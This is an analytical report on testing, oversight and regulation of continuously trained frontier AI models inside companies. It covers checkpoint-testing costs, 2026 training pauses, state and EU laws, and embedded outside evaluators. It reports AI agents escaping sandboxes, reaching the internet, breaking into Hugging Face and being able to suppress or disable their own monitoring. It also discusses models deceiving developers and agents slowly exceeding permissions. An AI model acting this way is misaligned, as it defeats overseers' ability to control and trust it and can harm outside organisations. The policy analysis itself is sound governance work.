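| Schedule | Training speed | A 3-month lead lasts | A 9-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train 1 day, stop 1 day to test | 50% | 6 months | 18 months |
| Train 7 days, stop 1 day to test | 88% | 24 months | 72 months |
| Train 30 days, stop 14 days to test | 68% | 9 months | 28 months |

The first schedule would be hard to defend to a board of directors, but the second might not be. If the company updates weekly, the second schedule still covers every version that goes into use.

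But OpenBrain can test each version without pausing training. It can freeze Monday's version, test it on Tuesday while a copy continues training, and start using it on Wednesday morning instead of Tuesday morning. The model in use is then always one day older than it would have been, a constant delay of about 1% of a three-month lead.

Using a slightly older model for research would also slow progress only a little. In the scenario, AI assistance raises the pace of algorithmic progress to 1.5 times the unaided pace in early 2026 and to three times by January 2027, so this multiplier doubles in about a year. At that rate, using a version one day older would lower the multiplier by about 0.2%, and using a version two weeks older would lower it by about 3%.

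The loss from pausing looks much larger late in the story, when Agent-4 makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Stopping it for a day would lose more than seven weeks of progress at the human pace. A rival two months behind would still gain only one day, but managers might focus on the seven weeks.

The harder problem is training data. If training continues during the test, Tuesday's training uses data generated by Monday's version, which nobody has approved yet. The company could generate data only with approved versions, so Tuesday's training would use data from Sunday's version. This would barely slow progress if slightly older data were nearly as good. But if each improvement depended on data from the version just before it, the company would have to wait two days instead of one to build on each improvement, and progress would fall back to half speed.

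Alternatively, the company could train on the unapproved data and discard the results if the version that produced the data failed its test. Suppose a version fails once every 50 days. With a one-day test, the company would lose two days' work per failure, or 4% of its progress, because it would discard both the training that produced the bad version and the next day's training on its output. With a two-week test, it would lose 15 days' work per failure, or 30%, not counting the time spent finding the cause.

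Requiring every checkpoint to pass safety tests before deployment places little burden on a developer until a version fails, when the burden becomes large. Competition therefore weakens the checks most after a failure, when managers have to decide whether to believe the result. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the oversight committee faces that decision with a rival close behind.

A company that makes separate releases faces the same pressure, and it can lose more by rejecting a model, including months of work and a launch that customers expect. thezvi thought OpenAI could skip GPT-6.1 Astra because its predecessor was less than a month old. Rejecting a single nightly update should be easier still. But a company that updates nightly has to run its tests every night, so it has more to gain from shortening them.

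### Signs that checks give way

Citing people familiar with the process, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to test new models for safety, where they had once had months. These people attributed the change to pressure on the company to release quickly and keep its lead. The newspaper also reported that some tests used earlier checkpoints, not the released versions. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, and that the checkpoints it tested were basically identical to the released models.

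Automation can shorten a test without weakening it, so a shorter testing period doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI checked less. But GPT-4o's sycophantic update, later that month, showed that automated evaluations can miss problems. The second part of OpenAI's reply matters more for continuous training, because small differences between checkpoints add up if a company relies on that reasoning for every checkpoint.

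OpenAI's safety leadership was also changing. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that the head of its Preparedness team, which handled catastrophic risks, had left the role weeks earlier without a public announcement. His predecessor had also left quietly, in July 2024. A spokesperson said OpenAI had put governance under a single Safety Advisory Group and spread the team's work across several other teams. These changes are weak evidence about the tests themselves, though a launch is probably easier to delay when one senior person is clearly responsible for that decision.

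In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a more important promise, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

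The argument is reasonable, but it is also the race-pressure argument, stated in a company's own policy. If every developer reasoned this way, only one with a comfortable lead would ever pause, and in a close race none would. A pledge with that condition therefore gives little protection in the scenario *AI 2027* describes, where a close race makes the pledge most necessary.

Still, Anthropic introduced its 24-hour hold on Mythos Preview that same month. The hold delayed one model by a day, whereas the abandoned pledge could have stopped the company's development indefinitely. Keeping only the shorter delay is roughly what the delay calculation would predict.

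### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI did stop work that summer of the kind that matters in the takeover chain. On 18 August it announced that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold. OpenAI also stopped research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then cleared each type of work individually before letting it resume. It wrote that meeting the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

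Smaller training runs and evaluations continued during OpenAI's pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secured systems first, so work on making models more powerful stayed on hold longer.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a model reached the live internet during training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, although the company didn't announce this until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that both RL training and internal inference of its frontier models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after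 the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI therefore held back its strongest models from internal use as well as stopping their training, much as the worried researchers in *AI 2027* ask the committee to do with Agent-4.

OpenAI used some of that time to have teams of agents attack its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services, which let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. A company that had restarted after fixing only the original mistake would have left those routes open.

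Eleven days is about 12% of a three-month lead, or about a fifth of the usual gap between OpenAI's flagship releases that summer. OpenAI says the burden is real but gives no figure. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports one measure of the wider disruption. Brockman said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and moved the engineers to securing its systems. OpenAI now wants rules that would impose similar burdens on its rivals, which gives it some reason to emphasize its own.

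Anthropic also held back work, saying in a post at the end of August that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated workplaces where models practise tasks, for several weeks. It had removed its pledge to pause six months earlier, so a company without a binding promise may still stop when it has a strong enough reason.

These decisions all followed visible failures. OpenAI's models had broken into another company, and Anthropic's had breached real organisations during tests. After such an incident, a developer that carries on risks lawsuits, regulation and losing customers. For a checkpoint gate to work, managers would have to stop when the only evidence is a worrying test result and nobody outside has noticed anything.

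One decision came closer to that. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines that level as capabilities that could create unprecedented new routes to severe harm, and requires safeguards for such a model during development as well as at release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements and said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI says Astra played no part in the Hugging Face break-in, so the company was responding to a test result under a rule it had adopted more than a year earlier.

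That and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra are better evidence of routine restraint than either pause. But both decisions came within weeks of an incident, when the whole company was paying attention, and Astra still launched in early September. The rule also concerned what the model could do, and a test showing that a model can break into a protected network is easier to act on than one showing that it has become slightly less honest.

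All of this evidence comes from companies in or near the lead, which can most easily delay a release. A company six months behind might decide differently because its plan depends on catching up. The public record is also biased, because companies announce their pauses, whereas a shortened test usually becomes public only if an insider talks to a journalist. The record of 2026 therefore makes it hard to claim that competition always leads companies to drop safety checks, but it gives little idea of how often they skip them.

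By November, OpenAI had made the new checks part of its ordinary development, or at least of its published procedures. It wrote that safety cases and stronger evidence of alignment now slow its releases. A year of releases without a serious incident would show whether the company still accepts the slower pace.

### Sharing the cost

If every leading developer accepted the same delay, none would lose ground to the others. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for something like this in his essay of 12 September 2026, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Its three steps are to give outside evaluators lasting access to each company, to coordinate the industry's pace, and to cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other developers.

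ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports support from Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected industry-wide coordination and argued that each company should take responsibility for its own products. One large developer outside an agreement may restore the competitive pressure if the others believe it could catch up while they wait.

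Competition law complicates any agreement to slow down, because the rivals involved could look like a cartel. *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, in The Free Press Journal, quotes Altman as saying that companies needn't wait for new laws or an antitrust exemption before they start giving the public more confidence. He also stressed that pacing doesn't mean stopping.

thezvi suggested a way round the problem that would need no agreement. With GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled, he thought Anthropic had the strongest model and could hold back its next top models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released an upgrade or someone else caught up. He specifically didn't ask for a public promise, because of the legal concerns. Such restraint lasts only while each company can see that the other is waiting, and a rival's internal models are hard to see.

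A court or legislature could impose the delay instead. Florida's attorney general asked a court for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until a third party had approved its guardrails. OpenAI responded that it was open to working with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". That reply serves OpenAI's interests, but its point about incentives is fair, because an order against one developer would let the others take the lead, whether or not it improved safety.

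OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). It is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. It is modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees brokers in the United States, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The three companies had first wanted federal oversight, but The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch SAFA without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027.

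*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, is the fullest account of the plan. SAFA would support outside testing before deployment, set rules for reporting incidents, define what companies must do to keep their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be included in the first round of assessments, and some people in the industry feared that SAFA would make it harder for them to compete.

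Common rules for testing before deployment would spread the burden of testing fairly evenly among the members. They would do less to offset the disadvantage a company faces if it keeps a powerful model out of its own research, unless SAFA counts internal use as deployment. A member could pass every release test and still gain on its rivals by using unapproved versions internally.

Whether any standard holds also depends on what the companies want. If each company would gladly run the tests as long as the others did, it mainly needs proof that they are running them. If a company would prefer to skip its tests while its rivals keep theirs, there must also be a penalty for breaking the rules. Public statements by Altman and Amodei suggest the first situation, but a company in the second would have good reason to make the same statements.

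Altman and Brockman's November proposal would apply the same capability thresholds to every developer, so more cautious ones don't fall behind. They think permission to pass the first threshold should depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the model. They also want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, though the limits could loosen as safety methods improve.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for perplexity as the measure earlier that month, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Log-perplexity is the average of

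−log p

over a fixed body of text, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Lower scores mean better predictions. On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before anyone crosses it, such as a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning.

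Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity has several weaknesses as a measure. Developers use different test sets, and the scores he published come from OpenAI's internal code, which its rivals presumably can't use to test their own models. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and near it a small improvement could mean a large gain in ability. A bigger problem for continuous training is that perplexity describes the base model before RL. Step-by-step reasoning has made models far more capable without lowering their perplexity, so months of daily RL could also make a model more capable without bringing it closer to the limit. OpenAI would use other evaluations alongside perplexity, and those would have to catch such changes.

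In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a METR employee who was unsure that it was the right measure for pacing, but thought it much better than counting computing power, because much of recent progress comes from using that power more efficiently. By publishing its scores, OpenAI also gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress, which makes the gesture more convincing than another statement of support.

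NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. The idea dates back to at least May 2023, when OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that leading developers could agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year, with a new organisation to back the agreement. Three and a half years later, OpenAI was still asking its rivals to agree on where the first limit should be.

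## Who oversees internal deployment

A failed test stops nothing unless someone sees the result in time, has the authority to refuse, and uses that authority when colleagues want to carry on. In June 2026, OpenAI staff investigated an alert about a hacking test but let the test continue, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed two weeks later.

When a company releases a model, outsiders can object even if nobody inside the company does. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists the ways problems come to light: users report faults, researchers and journalists investigate, and competitors look for weaknesses. Internal deployment has none of these outside checks. The only users are employees, and regulators have no independent way to find out which internal models exist or what the company uses them for. The paper contrasts this with nuclear power, where government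 inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where drug companies must submit trial plans before testing begins.

Internal models may also need closer monitoring than released ones. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let a model change experimental code or start training runs. A model with that access can influence every later product.

All of this also applies to a company that makes separate models, but outsiders have an occasion to ask questions when it releases one. They may never have such an occasion with a model that changes every night inside the company.

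### Who can refuse inside the companies

According to OpenAI's update on its voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025), a Safety Advisory Group drawn from several parts of the company assesses risks and safeguards and makes recommendations to the leadership. The leadership decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee sits above both. When OpenAI made the committee independent in 2024, The Decoder reported that it could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns.

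The committee now governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, not only releases, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose board the committee belongs to. Zico Kolter chairs it, and Paul Christiano, who evaluated frontier models for the US government, joined in September 2026. In principle, people outside management can therefore intervene before a model reaches the public.

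Overseers can only intervene in what they hear about. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that sees OpenAI's corporate restructuring as a loss for the public, called the Hugging Face incident the most significant test yet of the nonprofit's responsibility for safety. Even the leaders who handled the first alarms in July didn't know about the agents' message board, and a committee further from the work would have been less likely to hear about it.

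Oversight also depends on the staff who prepare the evidence. In a personal blog post, *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team*, Goryachev (2026) relays an August Financial Times report that OpenAI had folded its Preparedness team into other groups. This is weak evidence that oversight got worse, because the same people may still do the same tests.

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet its legal duties, but the framework mostly leaves out internal models. The safety review that the company announced in November fills part of that gap.

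Anthropic has given the final say to its executives. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, now replaced, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the main decisions about risk. They informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, covers internal models that Anthropic determines could pose significant extra risk. When Anthropic held Mythos Preview back for a day, its own research leaders reviewed the recommendation to lift the hold.

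Google DeepMind uses internal councils. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, councils such as the AGI Safety Council approved the company's response when a model neared a dangerous level of ability. The September 2025 version extended safety reviews from external launches to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

All three companies have some rule for internal deployment, but the people who apply it mostly work for the company that wants to use the model. A board committee could perhaps consider a new model every month or two, but not new weights every morning. Under continuous training, employees would therefore make almost every decision, and the committee would at best approve the procedure they follow.

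### What the law requires

As of December 2026, four sets of rules are relevant to internal models, but two are US state laws whose main duties haven't taken effect.

| Law | Main duties apply | What it requires for internal use | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Risk summaries about every three months; incident reports within 15 days | State officials, in confidence |
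| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Quarterly risk summaries; incident reports within 72 hours | State officials, in confidence |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Audits from January 2028 | Independent audits of compliance | The auditor; the public gets a summary |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Since August 2025 | A general safety framework; a detailed report once the model is on the market | The EU's AI Office |

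SB 53, the most direct of these, requires a large developer to assess and manage catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, and to send summaries of those assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services. But Kwon and Casper point out that the law leaves important terms undefined, including "extensively" in describing a company's use of a model. The state receives the summaries without the underlying test results and has no independent way to verify them. The law protects certain employees who report dangers, and their reports may be the most likely way for the state to learn that a summary is misleading.

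A company that updated its internal model nightly would produce about 90 versions between one summary and the next. SB 53 doesn't define which changes require a new disclosure in the meantime, so a single bad update would probably go unnoticed unless it caused a reportable incident. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. That could apply to one night's version, but the company could report the deception only if it detected it.

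New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal news site Mondaq. As Kwon and Casper described it in January 2026, the act resembled California's SB 53 but set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and had no whistleblower protections of its own. Developers have to register, so the state knows whom to ask, but registration doesn't reveal which models they use internally. The act would be no better than SB 53 for identifying an individual update.

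Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must pay for independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing and endorsed the bill, argues that credible audits require deep and secure access to information that companies don't publish.

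A compliance audit is only as strict as the rules it checks. If a company has promised to test every checkpoint before internal use, auditors can look for records of those tests. If it has promised to test only released models, it could pass the same audit while using untested models in its own research.

By checking a random sample of updates, auditors could probably catch a company that often skipped its tests, but they would probably miss a single skipped test. Suppose they pick 20 of a year's 365 nightly updates at random and check that each one passed the gate before use. If the company skipped the gate for one update in ten, the auditors would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one case. If it skipped the gate only once all year, the chance would be about 5%.

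The EU's rules are harder to apply to a model that never leaves the company. Kwon and Casper think the AI Act probably covers a system that a developer puts into service for its own use. But the Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and a model that both does AI research and maintains the company's software would be hard to classify. For general-purpose models like these, a detailed Model Report is due only when the company places the model on the market. Before that, the AI Office mainly has the company's general safety framework and any serious incident reports.

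Once a model is on the market, its report must also describe how the company uses it to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The AI Office might therefore learn that the company used last year's product to help train this year's internal model, without receiving a report on the internal model. Updates to a marketed model require a new assessment if they undermine the case for its safety, but the company judges whether they have.

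No existing rule would reliably catch one bad update among hundreds. Separate releases get more oversight only if the company eventually sells each model, because selling a new model triggers a new report in Europe and using it only internally does not.

State officials can also act after something has gone wrong. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the July hacking. The office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, which are far older than any AI statute and don't depend on whether a model was for sale.

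A lawsuit can make a company pay for carelessness during training, but the state has to learn about it first. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, and that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

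### What regulators can't see, and what companies could tell them

Kwon and Casper describe three kinds of weakness in these laws. The scope is ambiguous because the laws don't clearly separate exempt research from regulated use. Compliance is static because the rules call for assessments at particular moments, while internal systems keep changing. Regulators also lack information because they often need to know about a model before they can demand more details.

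The second weakness is the most relevant to continuous training. Customers usually want a product to stay the same for a while, so companies that sell models have a reason to release distinct versions, but employees may be happy with a model that improves every day. Kwon and Casper add that an internal system may use other AI systems, change code they depend on and launch training runs that alter them. Approving one set of weights wouldn't cover what several such systems do together.

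Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose questions for developers to answer. The questions cover any model that does privileged work such as AI research, safety testing or generating training data, even if the public can use the same model. Definitions that cover only models unavailable to outsiders leave a loophole, because a company could release a model and still give its own copies a far more powerful role.

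Some of their questions concern how a model scores on public tests of AI research skill and what share of the company's internal computing goes to internally deployed models. Others concern how staff use the model, including whether it usually works without human direction for minutes, hours or days, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The company should also disclose what safeguards it has, how it has tried to defeat them, which uses it forbids and who has access to the model.

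The question about human review would be particularly useful for a model in continuous training. If people reviewed 90% of changes in March and 20% in September, an outsider could see control passing to the model without knowing what the changes were. A single score on a test of research skill would not show this.

Disclosure might reveal a company's new training run to rivals months early, or give a misaligned model details that help it evade monitoring. News that one company had moved most of its computing to internal research might also push others to do the same. Charnock and colleagues think companies can avoid most of these problems by publishing summaries and giving the details only to regulators or trusted outsiders. They accept that regulators might dislike what a company tells them, but argue that the company is still better off finding a dangerous practice before it causes an accident.

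To limit the work involved, they suggest that developers report test scores after each major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Few nightly updates would count as major, so an outsider would see four results a year. Those could reveal a steady rise in ability, but not which night something went wrong. For anyone to notice drift in the model's values, developers would have to follow the same schedule in reporting the proposed scores for misalignment and for how easily humans can monitor the model.

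### Whether Anthropic reported on Mythos Preview in time

A company's own reporting rules can leave room for dispute about when it must report, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff began using the model on 24 February 2026, and the company published its assessment of the alignment risk 42 days later, on 7 April. A critic argued in a forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy may have required the assessment sooner.

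Under section 3.1 of that policy, Anthropic had to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, if it determined that an internal model could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models", it had to publish a discussion of that model within 30 days. At a minimum, this applied to any model it was deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A separate clause required a discussion when Anthropic publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in the last report.

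If Anthropic had decided on the first day that Mythos Preview qualified, the discussion would have been due around 25 March. But the policy didn't specify when Anthropic had to decide. Anthropic could also argue that the model never qualified, because the company judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", and a very low risk may not be a significant one. Yet Anthropic had acknowledged in the system card that the model could significantly affect the earlier risk assessment. The critic thought the 30-day question was unclear.

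The critic thought a breach of the public-deployment clause was more likely. Anthropic's launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, had used the model for several weeks before the announcement. One commenter replied that "public deployment" most naturally means that a member of the public can use the model, which was never the case. Others answered that Anthropic had cited the rule on releasing a significantly more capable model when it explained in its own system card why it was publishing the assessment. Nobody in the discussion said they spoke for Anthropic.

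The wording on the 30-day deadline seems loose enough to support either side, which is itself a problem. A deadline that starts when a company makes a decision does little to speed up that decision. Even a strict 30-day deadline would come too late for a model that changes daily, because staff would have used about 30 versions by the time the discussion appeared.

Anthropic changed the comparison in version 3.1, published on 2 April. The test became whether an internal model poses significant risks beyond those of models covered in a previous Risk Report. This baseline is fairly stable because the reports come months apart, but any drift Anthropic accepts in one report becomes part of the baseline for the next.

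### Outside assessors at OpenAI

After Amodei promised in September 2026 to admit independent evaluators, Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give them "employee-like access". Apollo Research explained in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this access matters because outside testers had often received only the final checkpoint, from which they couldn't tell whether a company's monitors covered all its uses of the model.

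On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work with its internal models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which it had agreed to independent assessment of its safety controls.

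METR's review of OpenAI's largest RL run comes closest to an outside check on drift. METR can sample checkpoints from the run, along with records of what the model did and what the monitors flagged, and it sets its own priorities within the run. It could therefore compare a late version with an early one, as a company would compare a new version with a fixed reference. But this first phase covers only that run, and OpenAI acknowledged that it was narrower than the survey METR had proposed.

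Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how six people from Apollo will spend four months at the company. They will investigate whether training rewards models for undermining their developer's controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether it would show in a model's reasoning. They too will have access to selected training checkpoints.

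Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests. It will have access to a few models, including at least one that is internal-only, and to their unedited written reasoning. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

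None of the four can stop a model from being used. Their influence depends on whom they can tell, and OpenAI has limited that. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

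Transluce accepted a stricter limit. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it can't publish results about internal-only models, so the public will see results only for models OpenAI has released. But the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the complete findings. This gives people with authority over OpenAI evidence that doesn't come from its management, which may matter more for a gate than publication.

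Critics argued that these terms fell well short of what Altman had promised. Transluce itself wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. If an employee contacts Apollo without OpenAI's advance approval, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee worried about last night's update might well keep quiet.

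Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) added that OpenAI could approve the members of some assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Transluce's terms allow OpenAI to screen staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want to do this, but it could also use the power to keep out its sharpest critics.

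Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI later fired him and two other safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately while working with outsiders. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to withdraw quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, who had earlier written about safety cases for scheming, recalled asking colleagues why they were still negotiating small improvements in access when Altman had already promised far more. All three have a grievance against the company, but they also saw the negotiations from the inside.

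OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access and information on how test results affect release decisions. thezvi welcomed the work as a first step, but noted that none of the four assessors had the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

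### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic has come closer to keeping the promise, at least with one evaluator. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

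Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

Its other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of biological and chemical risks, needs approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists verifying that a company keeps its safety commitments among the purposes of embedded evaluators. OpenAI's first phase does not include this verification.

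Neither arrangement gives an outsider the power to block the use of a checkpoint. METR can find out whether Anthropic tested its checkpoints and report if it didn't, but Anthropic still decides whether to use them and chooses its own evaluators. A law could require the outside review that Anthropic now allows voluntarily, though lawmakers would have to decide whether outsiders should only inspect the process or also control which checkpoints are used.

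Google also gave METR access, for a shorter exercise. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and had access to each company's most capable internal models. A month of access can reveal how a company works, but a continuously trained model would change about thirty times in that time.

### The company's own interest

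A company may not need much outside pressure to keep a treacherous model away from its own work. If the model sabotages research, the company wastes computing power and acts on false results. If it steals credentials or copies its weights to another machine, the company loses its most valuable property. The company suffers this damage directly, whereas a customer harmed by a released model may have trouble proving it. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview for a day to protect itself, though no regulator had asked it to.

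This is a good reason to expect some kind of gate before internal deployment, but a weaker reason to expect a strict enough one, because the company doesn't bear all the harm. Suppose a two-week delay costs $50 million, and the new version has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $48 billion. The company's expected loss is $20 million, so it saves money by skipping the delay. The total expected loss, including the company's, is $500 million, ten times the cost of the delay. These figures are invented, but the harm from a loss of control would fall mostly on people outside the company.

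A company's self-interest also works better against obvious sabotage than against slow drift. An agent that deletes a colleague's files soon loses its access, but one that works quickly and exceeds its permissions a little more each month may seem worth keeping, especially to managers comparing it with a rival's agent.

A company can discover a safety problem late even when it has a strong interest in finding it. According to California's complaint, as reported in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI found and reported the weakness itself, as we would expect from the argument from self-interest, but the agents were already working inside the company.
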